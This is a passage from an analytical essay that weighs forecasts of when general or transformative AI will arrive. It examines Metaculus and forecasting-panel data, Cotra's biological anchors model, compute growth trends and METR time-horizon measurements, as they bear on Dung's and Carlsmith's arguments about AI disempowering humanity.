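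| Game or robotics | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The criteria have changed slightly. The version that Manifold copied required an average of 90% on the knowledge test and at least 75% in every field. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the knowledge test required only the 90% average.

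Neither set of criteria describes an AI that could disempower humanity. A system might meet all the criteria for general AI and still be unable to do most office jobs. Another might be PAI in Dung's sense, because it is better than every human at hacking and strategy, but fail to meet the criteria because it couldn't build the model car. Both questions are also about when a system will exist, so the forecasts already include the possible effects of bans and wars.

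### How the dates have moved

The table lists the available figures for the community's median forecast. The date for early 2020 is an inference from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which reports that the date forecast in July 2023 was about 25 years earlier than the one forecast in early 2020.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
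|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| April 2021 | 2038 | | Carlsmith |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| January 2024 | | 2032 | Bales and colleagues |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
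| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The AGI dates used by Carlsmith (2038) and by Bales and colleagues (2032) come from different forecasting questions, so the six-year gap between them does not show how much forecasts changed. On the question Carlsmith apparently used, the median moved about twelve years earlier in a little over two years.

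The median date for weakly general AI then moved fourteen months later between August 2025 and June 2026. Most of that change could have happened without any evidence of slower AI progress. If people think an event is equally likely in every month, their median date moves one month later for each month that passes without it. Nearly ten months passed between the two forecasts, and the expected wait grew only from about 20 months to 24.

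By late October 2026 the wait had fallen to ten months. The community put a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This is possible because the question resolves to the day a system's abilities first became public, even if the judges decide later that it qualifies. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists and that nobody has put it through the tests.

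The median for general AI has moved more. It moved three years later between February and October 2025, and more than two years earlier between June and October 2026. FutureSearch found a similar reversal in the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who publish and regularly revise their own AGI dates. They moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

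Forecasts should respond to news, but these swings are too large for an argument to depend much on whether the forecast is 2030 or 2033. They matter less for premises dated 2070 or 2100, since in October 2026 the community put a 75% probability on general AI arriving before the end of October 2036.

The answers to related questions on Metaculus don't fit together very well. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the October 2026 median for weakly general AI gives early 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't add up exactly, but superintelligence should not come before general AI. The general AI question requires a system that can assemble a model car, and a superintelligence should be able to do that.

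Metaculus forecasters also gave only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Their predicted dates for AGI therefore don't imply that they accept the rest of Dung's argument, although extinction is only one form of disempowerment. The 1% is weak evidence because no forecaster would be alive to earn points for correctly predicting extinction.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

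People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who answer questions about AGI are probably more interested in AI than most. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruits panels of experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Most superforecasters qualified through a large geopolitical tournament, and others through the website Good Judgment Open. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), earlier research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

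In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts worked in teams, explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. One question defined AGI by criteria much like those Metaculus uses for general AI. The 33 superforecasters who answered gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT was released, but their estimate is still far below the 50% chance by 2032 that Metaculus showed in January 2024.

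The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports results for some of the tournament's short-range questions that have since resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI achieved, and experts 21% to 44%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more, despite their better general forecasting records.

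The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and sends new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total.

LEAP's AGI question requires a system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 2025 professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the April and May 2026 round. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance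 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the experts' even-odds date, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough correction:

P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional probability reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. These figures fit Carlsmith's and Dung's arguments better than the AI Impacts survey figures do. LEAP's standard leaves out physical work, and a system that met it would outperform nearly all scientists and strategists. Such a system would therefore come much closer to PAI and to the first of Carlsmith's three properties.

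LEAP's question resolves when a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so respondents are partly predicting other people's opinions. In an earlier round with a similar format, the institute asked what share of the panel would later choose a given description of AI in 2030, and at first reported the answers as if they were the experts' own probabilities. It corrected the wording after readers objected.

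LEAP's experts may be repeating the mistake of the tournament's participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts also expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, a forecast that people can check long before 2050.

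A forecast from the Sentinel team comes closer to what Dung's first premise requires. It is for the arrival of superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming that no catastrophe happens and that neither governments nor developers slow the work down. The team's estimates run from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. Assuming no slowdown largely removes the problem of counting a ban twice.

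These dates are hard to combine. The synthesis by Wynroe and colleagues, which Bales and colleagues cite, weights each forecast by how much staff at the research group Epoch AI trust it. Epoch AI warns that its sources define AGI in different ways, so the combined timeline mixes forecasts of slightly different things.

### Older predictions

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

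Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI, and reduced each timeline to a single date for comparison. More than a third of the dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed, which suggests that expertise doesn't help with this question.

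Several current forecasts give dates 15 to 25 years away. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 put the date for even odds of HLMI 18 years away, and LEAP's conditional medians are 21 and 24 years away. Parts of the record don't fit the sceptical view that people always put human-level AI about twenty years away, close enough to excite interest but too distant to be proved wrong soon. In 2016 the researchers' date was 45 years away, and it moved closer after the technology visibly improved. Metaculus users now expect general AI in about four years, so their forecast can be checked fairly soon.

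The record of failed predictions is also lopsided, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can have failed. Someone who predicted in 1965 that it would take 500 years may turn out to be much further off than Simon, but nobody can count this as an error yet. Every failed prediction so far would therefore be too early whether or not forecasters lean towards early dates. The stronger evidence against the early researchers is that they confidently gave short deadlines and missed them by decades.

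### What past errors imply for long-range forecasts

Superforecasters earned their reputation on many questions that resolved fairly quickly. If one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 70%, we need results from many similar questions to tell which of them is better calibrated. AGI will arrive only once, and nobody has a long enough record of thirty-year technology forecasts for us to check their calibration.

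Skill in one kind of forecasting may also not carry over to another. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than subject experts on AI questions that looked only three years ahead, possibly because expecting things to stay roughly as they are works well for elections and wars but badly for a technology that is improving fast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports a similar limit in AI systems that make forecasts. These systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did much worse on questions about what would happen if some other event occurred.

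People have predicted human-level AI too early, while recent panels have predicted benchmark scores that were too low. Both errors are possible at once because a system can pass a test before it has the broad ability that the test was supposed to indicate. It would therefore be hasty to move every AGI date earlier because of the institute's finding about benchmarks, or later because of the failed predictions of the 1960s.

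The recent errors deserve more weight because they concern the technology that people are now building. They give some reason to put more probability on early dates than LEAP's experts do. How much more depends on how closely benchmark scores track the abilities that matter for disempowerment.

Otherwise, the record mainly supports a wide spread of dates. This counts against both certainty that AGI will arrive by 2030 and confident denial. Dung's "significant probability" would look unreasonable only if LEAP's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 were much too low.

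## Compute trends and biological anchors

Dung argues from training compute, which is measurable, as well as from the judgements collected by surveys and forecasting platforms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it has grown fast for years. Extrapolating this growth gives a date for AGI only if we also know how much compute AGI would take. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate this for transformative AI (TAI) by comparing AI training with the computation that brains and evolution have performed. Dung uses one half of her model, and Carlsmith uses its final result.

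### Dung's argument from scale

Dung first argues that making current kinds of model larger, perhaps with moderate adjustments, is enough to produce AGI. He then argues that, if so, enough compute to do it will be available before 2100.

For the first step he relies partly on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that their errors fell along a smooth curve. For compute, the curve is roughly

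L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant they fitted to the data. L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in a text. This is the logarithmic score Metaculus uses for its forecasters, with the sign reversed, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with an exponent of about 0.076, and for the amount of training text, with an exponent of about 0.095. Each curve holds only when the other factors do not limit the model's performance.

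Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The formula predicts how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next token, though each further gain takes more compute than the last. It doesn't predict whether the model will be able to prove theorems or plan a business. Dung accepts this, but links lower loss to broader abilities by observing that scores on nearly all interesting tests have also risen with scale, and that models have gained abilities nobody trained them for. One example is few-shot learning, where a model picks up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions.

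He also thinks that GPT-4 is closer to human-level reasoning than to GPT-1 in usefulness and test scores, so it would be an odd coincidence if scaling stopped bringing improvement in the shorter stretch that remains. This argument requires comparing the two distances, but there is no agreed unit of ability for doing so. If the missing abilities differ in kind from those that improved between GPT-1 and GPT-4, test scores may understate how far GPT-4 is from human-level reasoning.

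For the second step, Dung relies on Cotra's projection that training compute will grow ten-billion-fold by 2100. He calls this growth astronomical but doesn't estimate how much compute AGI would require. If AGI needed fifteen orders of magnitude more compute than the models of 2025, Dung's first step, that scaling is enough, would still be true, but the projected ten orders of magnitude would leave developers short. Cotra spends most of her effort estimating how much compute is required.

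### How much compute would be enough

Cotra asks when developers will be able to afford the training of a "transformative model". She means a single model that would amount to transformative AI once developers ran many copies of it. For each year she compares two quantities:

compute required = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ gains from better algorithms

compute affordable = FLOP per dollar × dollars a developer would spend

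The probability for a year is the probability that the affordable amount is at least as large as the required amount.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the model, gives some reasons for treating compute as the bottleneck. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Compute is also much easier to measure than the quality of data or ideas.

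The requirement with 2020 methods is the hard part. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, since engineers' designs are probably less efficient than those of natural selection. For the hypotheses she trusts most, she then calculates:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

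F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters, where α is about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. It could be a second for predicting the next word, or years for learning to run a research project, because the results take that long to come in.

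With these central values, K × P^α is about 10¹³ and the total is about 10²⁹ × H. Cotra's full distributions, which allow for uncertainty in every input, are centred closer to 10³⁰ × H. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and splits its possible values into short, medium and long horizons.

Three other hypotheses start from different facts about biology. For the genome anchor, she assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. For the evolution anchor, she supposes that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second (her guess for a nematode worm), and that this went on for about 10¹⁶ seconds. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

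| Hypothesis | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Model on the scale of a brain, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Model on the scale of a brain, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
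| Long horizon | Model on the scale of a brain, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each hypothesis gives the lowest compute requirement. She gives about 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis or one that requires less compute, but says she could understand someone giving only a third.

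She spent less effort on estimating how much compute developers could afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and stops falling after a millionfold drop. She assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between hypotheses. She also assumed that the largest developer spends $1 billion on a single training run in 2025 and doubles this every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

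Combining the two sides gives a probability of about 8% that a transformative model is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050. She considers medians from 2040 to 2080 reasonable.

Like the AI Impacts dates for HLMI, these figures concern feasibility and are not lowered to account for a possible ban, so they suit Dung's first premise. But the compute might be affordable years before anyone has the data, training environments and engineering skill to use it well. Cotra thought such obstacles made her probabilities too high for the near future. She thought her probabilities were too low for later decades, because researchers would probably have found cheaper methods by then than scaling up the models of 2020. Dung's date of 2100 falls in this later period.

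### The lifetime anchor

The smallest anchor is the easiest to compare with real training runs. Cotra takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time a person needs to grow from birth to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

In 2019 DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. Taken literally, the anchor would have implied that a transformative model needed just ten times as much compute. Cotra instead moved the median up by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and admitted that she chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily".

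Her main reason was that AI learns from far more experience than people do. The text used to train GPT-3 would take about a hundred human lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of ten thousand lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations, for example about faces and solid objects, that a model has to learn during training. Cotra also drew on a comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, which found that the cost of *making* an artefact was usually three to five orders of magnitude higher than nature's.

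She then made a second correction, reasoning that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. She gave no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's compute and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

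Developers have since passed the unadjusted anchor. According to Epoch AI, Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Training Grok 4 therefore took about 500 times the computation a human brain performs in 32 years. No new industrial revolution has followed so far, so Cotra was right not to use the raw figure.

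The adjusted figure is harder to judge because it assumes 2020 methods, while a model trained in 2025 benefits from five years of improvements. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, Grok 4's compute was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, still below the adjusted median of 10²⁸. With the faster estimates of algorithmic progress discussed below, it was equivalent to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above the median. Passing the median would be some evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, to which Cotra gave only 5%. It would hardly affect the other hypotheses, whose compute estimates start a hundred times higher.

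### Ten orders of magnitude by 2100

Dung's ten orders of magnitude are close to what Cotra's assumptions imply. Cheaper hardware contributes up to six. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2100 will be about $2 trillion, roughly 2,000 times the $1 billion assumed for 2025. This adds just over three orders of magnitude, for a total slightly above nine.

The 2020 projection held up reasonably well over its first five years. AlphaStar's figures imply about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If the price of compute halved twice by 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, very near the estimate for Grok 4. The agreement is partly luck, since both the AlphaStar cost and the Grok 4 estimate are rough.

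The increase of ten orders of magnitude that Dung expects between 2025 and 2100 works out to growth of 10^(10/75), or about 1.36 times a year, if spread evenly. Actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew ten-billion-fold from 2010 to 2022, so the increase Dung expects over 75 years had already happened in about twelve. It estimates that training compute for leading models has grown around fivefold a year since 2020.

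| Growth in training compute | Per year | Time to grow ten billion times |
|---|---|---|
| Even growth from 2025 to 2100 | 1.36 times | 75 years |
| Cotra's assumptions before either limit is reached | 1.87 times | 37 years |
| Epoch AI's estimate since 2020 | 5 times | 14 years |
| 2010 to 2022 | 6.8 times | 12 years |

Extending the fivefold rate for fourteen years would be a mistake, because most of that growth has come from developers spending more on each run. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, it will fall about 50-fold in fourteen years, and spending would still have to grow nearly 200 million-fold. If the first training run cost $1 billion, the last would cost more than a thousand times the world's annual output. Unless hardware improves far faster than it has, growth will slow well before then, and shortages of electricity or data may slow it sooner.

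The rate of 1.36 is no safer as a forecast for any particular decade, because it averages fast early growth and slow later growth. It is barely above the 1.32 times a year that cheaper hardware alone would provide on Cotra's assumptions, so using it for the 2020s would mean assuming that developers have almost stopped increasing their budgets. The slow later growth depends on a guess about how far hardware can improve, and Cotra considered her own hardware forecasts unreliable after about 2040. The total could be much larger if someone develops a new kind of chip, or smaller if there is a war over chip factories.

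Dung's argument doesn't require a constant growth rate, because it depends only on the total by 2100. If compute grew fivefold each year until 2030, growth of about 24% a year over the remaining seventy years would be enough. So his figure is fairly cautious, provided that technological progress continues at all.

Adding ten orders of magnitude to Grok 4's compute gives 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That exceeds the median compute requirements under the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, to which Cotra gives 65% of her weight. Reaching the long-horizon median would take a further 20-fold gain from better algorithms, and reaching the evolution median would take a 20,000-fold gain, which is within the largest gain she allowed for. Dung's second step is therefore plausible if one accepts something like Cotra's estimates, but otherwise its only support is the impression that a ten-billion-fold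 increase is very large.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that people had spent decades using estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AGI would arrive, and that their predictions were no good. Bostrom's 1998 prediction used the same kind of comparison. *Bio Anchors*, an online summary of the dispute, presents Yudkowsky's position as being that when AGI is really two years away, someone will still be publishing a biological estimate that puts it thirty years away.

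The underlying argument is that the compute a task takes depends on how well the programmer understands it. A brain and a computer program may do the same task in such different ways that we can infer almost nothing about how much compute one needs from how much the other uses. If researchers discover a much better method, the requirement could fall by many orders of magnitude at once. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from such a discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that he also expected it sooner than Cotra did, though he offered few numbers.

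Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra does not make, such as that developers will build transformative AI by training one enormous model with the methods of 2020. In another post on Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. If brute force would work by some year, a cleverer approach could work earlier, so the brute-force date is roughly the latest one to expect.

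This reply helps Dung more than it helps anyone who wants to know whether to expect AGI in 2035 or 2055. He only needs AGI to be feasible by 2100, and an unexpected discovery that brought the date forward would make his premise more likely, so a sceptic about the timing premise can hardly use Yudkowsky's objection. But Cotra's latest date is a limit only if brute force would succeed. She considers the possibility that present training methods could never find a transformative model, however large the search, because they would keep getting stuck on inferior ones. She sees no strong reason to believe this, but someone who does believe it has no reason to accept her latest date.

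Open Philanthropy's side also responded to criticism of the track record. According to *Bio Anchors*, Cotra tried to show that her method would have pointed to around 2050 if someone had applied it in earlier years. A forecast that stays at the same date is better than one that is always thirty years off. However, she ran this test with hindsight, and she changed her own forecast within two years.

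### The choice of anchors and inputs

The medians in the table span thirteen orders of magnitude, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the full distribution spans more than twenty. With a range this wide, it is fair to ask what biology contributes to the estimate. The lifetime and evolution figures are at least calculated from biological data, but the weights that turn them into a date are, as Cotra acknowledges, more debatable and depend on each person's intuitions.

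David Roodman, a colleague who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected mainly to what he called its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post about his review. Estimates can be combined in two ways. Suppose one method gives 10³¹ FLOP and another gives 10³⁷. If both are equally precise measurements of the same thing, the standard Bayesian procedure gives 10³⁴, with less uncertainty than either estimate alone. But if they are rival theories and at most one is right, 10³⁴ may be the least likely answer, and one should keep both possibilities and weight them. Cotra takes this second approach, which seems right because her hypotheses contradict one another, but the result then depends heavily on the weights.

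The choice of anchor matters less when the amount of affordable compute is growing quickly. Moving all the weight from short to long horizons raises the median requirement by seven orders of magnitude. At Cotra's early growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms combined, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and takes 18 years to increase that much. If it instead grows by a factor of 14 a year, it takes six years. Once spending reaches its limit, however, growth slows and the remaining increase again takes decades.

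That figure of 14 combines Epoch AI's fivefold growth in compute with an estimate of algorithmic progress from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024). The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Cotra had started from a study of image recognition, which found that efficiency had improved 44-fold in about seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not tune their methods against a target they had never reached. Over the five years to 2025, her assumption gives a gain of about 4-fold, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues gives about 180-fold.

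A faster rate would bring the short-horizon median much closer. Grok 4's compute, in 2020 terms, would be about a hundred times short of it. If compute in those terms grew 14 times a year, developers would reach the median in under two years, around 2027. But Ho and colleagues measured efficiency at predicting text, and nobody knows whether efficiency at learning transformative tasks has improved equally fast. Their data also end in 2023.

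Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast when transformative AI would arrive, as well as hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, which are inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their dates for transformative AI were later than those the model produced from their inputs. They must have doubted something else in the model, perhaps Cotra's estimates of how much compute is required or the idea that transformative AI arrives soon after that compute becomes affordable.

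### Revisions since 2020

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She did so partly because she now thought that training on short tasks might be enough, without teaching a model over long horizons how to learn new skills. She had also seen continued progress and little evidence against scaling. She also lowered the threshold she had in mind to an AI that could automate AI research, which might then quickly produce everything else.

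The last of these alters the event being forecast as well as the estimate, so part of the ten-year shift comes from forecasting a different event. The shift also shows how much the model's results depend on its user's choices. Within two years, its designer had adopted the earliest median she had called reasonable in 2020, mostly by reconsidering what kind of training was needed.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back on the original more critically. It credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scaling and the AI boom, and finds that most of her disputed assumptions have held up. But it judges that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and places current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That is too strong as a description of expert opinion, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in spring 2026, reached even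 odds only after 2050. It fairly describes the views of people who expect present methods to lead to AGI, as Cotra's model assumes they will, given enough compute.

### What stands behind Carlsmith's 65%

Besides Cotra's model, Carlsmith names two other Open Philanthropy investigations, by David Roodman and Tom Davidson, that inform his view of the timing. He quotes no figures from either.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did not study AI. He fitted a model to estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years. Leaving out its random shocks, the model has output Y growing as

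dY/dt = a × Y^(1+B)

In Roodman's growth model, output grows by a constant percentage if the parameter B is zero. If B is greater than zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The long historical record fits a positive B, and his median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy may be unstable, not as a literal forecast. The result gives some reason not to dismiss very fast change this century, but the model does not include AI, and recent growth has been slower than the fitted curve implies.

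Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, asked what someone should believe who knew only how long researchers had been trying to build AGI and how such efforts usually go. In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with an unknown chance of success. After m failed years, the chance of success within the next n is

n / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

where f is the chance one would have given the first year. Suppose f is 1/300 and the attempts began in 1956, so that 64 had failed by 2020. The formula then gives 4% by 2036, 12% by 2070 and 18% by 2100. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8%, because he also allowed for growth in the number of researchers and in compute.

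Davidson's approach therefore points to a much lower probability than Cotra's. A participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also recalls a large difference, and remembers Cotra's as the only Open Philanthropy report with a median about thirty years away. The simple version of Davidson's formula gives 12% for 2070, just above the level that Carlsmith called "weirdly confident". This starting point leaves out everything we know about how AI systems work and how much they have improved, so it doesn't refute a 65% estimate. But most of the increase from 12% to 65% has to come from evidence about scaling and the systems themselves.

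Carlsmith also needed the estimate to carry over from transformative AI to APS systems. Epoch AI's guide makes this look easier, since it suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same biological anchors under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI, because her estimate rests mainly on the comparison with the brain. A model on the scale of a brain is about as natural an estimate for an APS system as for a transformative one. But if several thresholds would all have produced roughly the same date, we cannot use that date to determine which of them AI will reach first, or how many years will separate them.

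## What current systems can do

More compute brings AGI closer only if it keeps making models more capable. Dung expects it will, and he gives two arguments based on what language models could already do when he wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

### The coincidence argument

Premise by premise, Dung's comparison of GPT-1, GPT-4 and human-level reasoning runs:

1. In usefulness and test scores, GPT-4 is further from GPT-1 than from human-level reasoning.
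2. Scaling carried language models across the larger of these gaps.
3. It would be quite a coincidence if scaling stopped helping in the short stretch before human level.
4. So further scaling will probably bring models to human level.

How strong step 3 is depends on how far past human level scaling could go. Put GPT-1 at 0 on a line, human-level reasoning at 1 and GPT-4 at g. Suppose scaling stops working at some unknown point, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and M. Since it was still working at g,

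P(it stops before human level) = (1 − g) / (M − g)

With g = 0.7, this probability is 9% if M is 4 but 60% if M is 1.2. Stopping short would seem a coincidence only to someone who already thinks that scaling could take models well beyond humans.

Language models might level off near human ability because they learn from text people wrote. Dung replies in a footnote that models process information faster than people and have a larger working memory, so they could reach superhuman reasoning from human data. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solutions that a computer can check. This strengthens his reply more for mathematics and programming, where checking is easy, than for fields where it is hard.

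Ordinary tests can't provide the common scale that step 1 requires. Models soon reach the top of each test, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

### Time horizons as a common scale

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, devised the nearest thing to a common scale. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the 228 software tasks that METR was using until mid-2026. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted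 a curve for p, the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half.

Most of the figures in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026). The GPT-2 figure comes from an emptysqua.re review of METR's original study. The last row is less certain because *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) takes it from another outlet's account of METR's November 2026 update.

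| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The series leaves out GPT-1. The horizon grew 120-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about seven doublings. Getting from GPT-4 to a 40-hour week would take another 600-fold increase, a little over nine doublings, and getting to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about fifteen. The gap from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would be larger than the gap from GPT-4 to a 40-hour week only if GPT-1's horizon were under 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than any of METR's tasks. By this measure, Dung's step 1 was doubtful when he wrote it, and almost certainly false if human-level reasoning includes the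 ability to carry out a year's project.

Doublings of the time horizon do not all represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the doublings after it required little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why longer tasks should follow the present pattern.

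Dung expected progress to continue for some time after GPT-4, and that prediction has held up better than his reason for it. Models have since gone from completing four-minute tasks to completing tasks of many hours. New training methods account for part of the gain, but Dung had allowed for "moderate adjustments" to the models of 2023.

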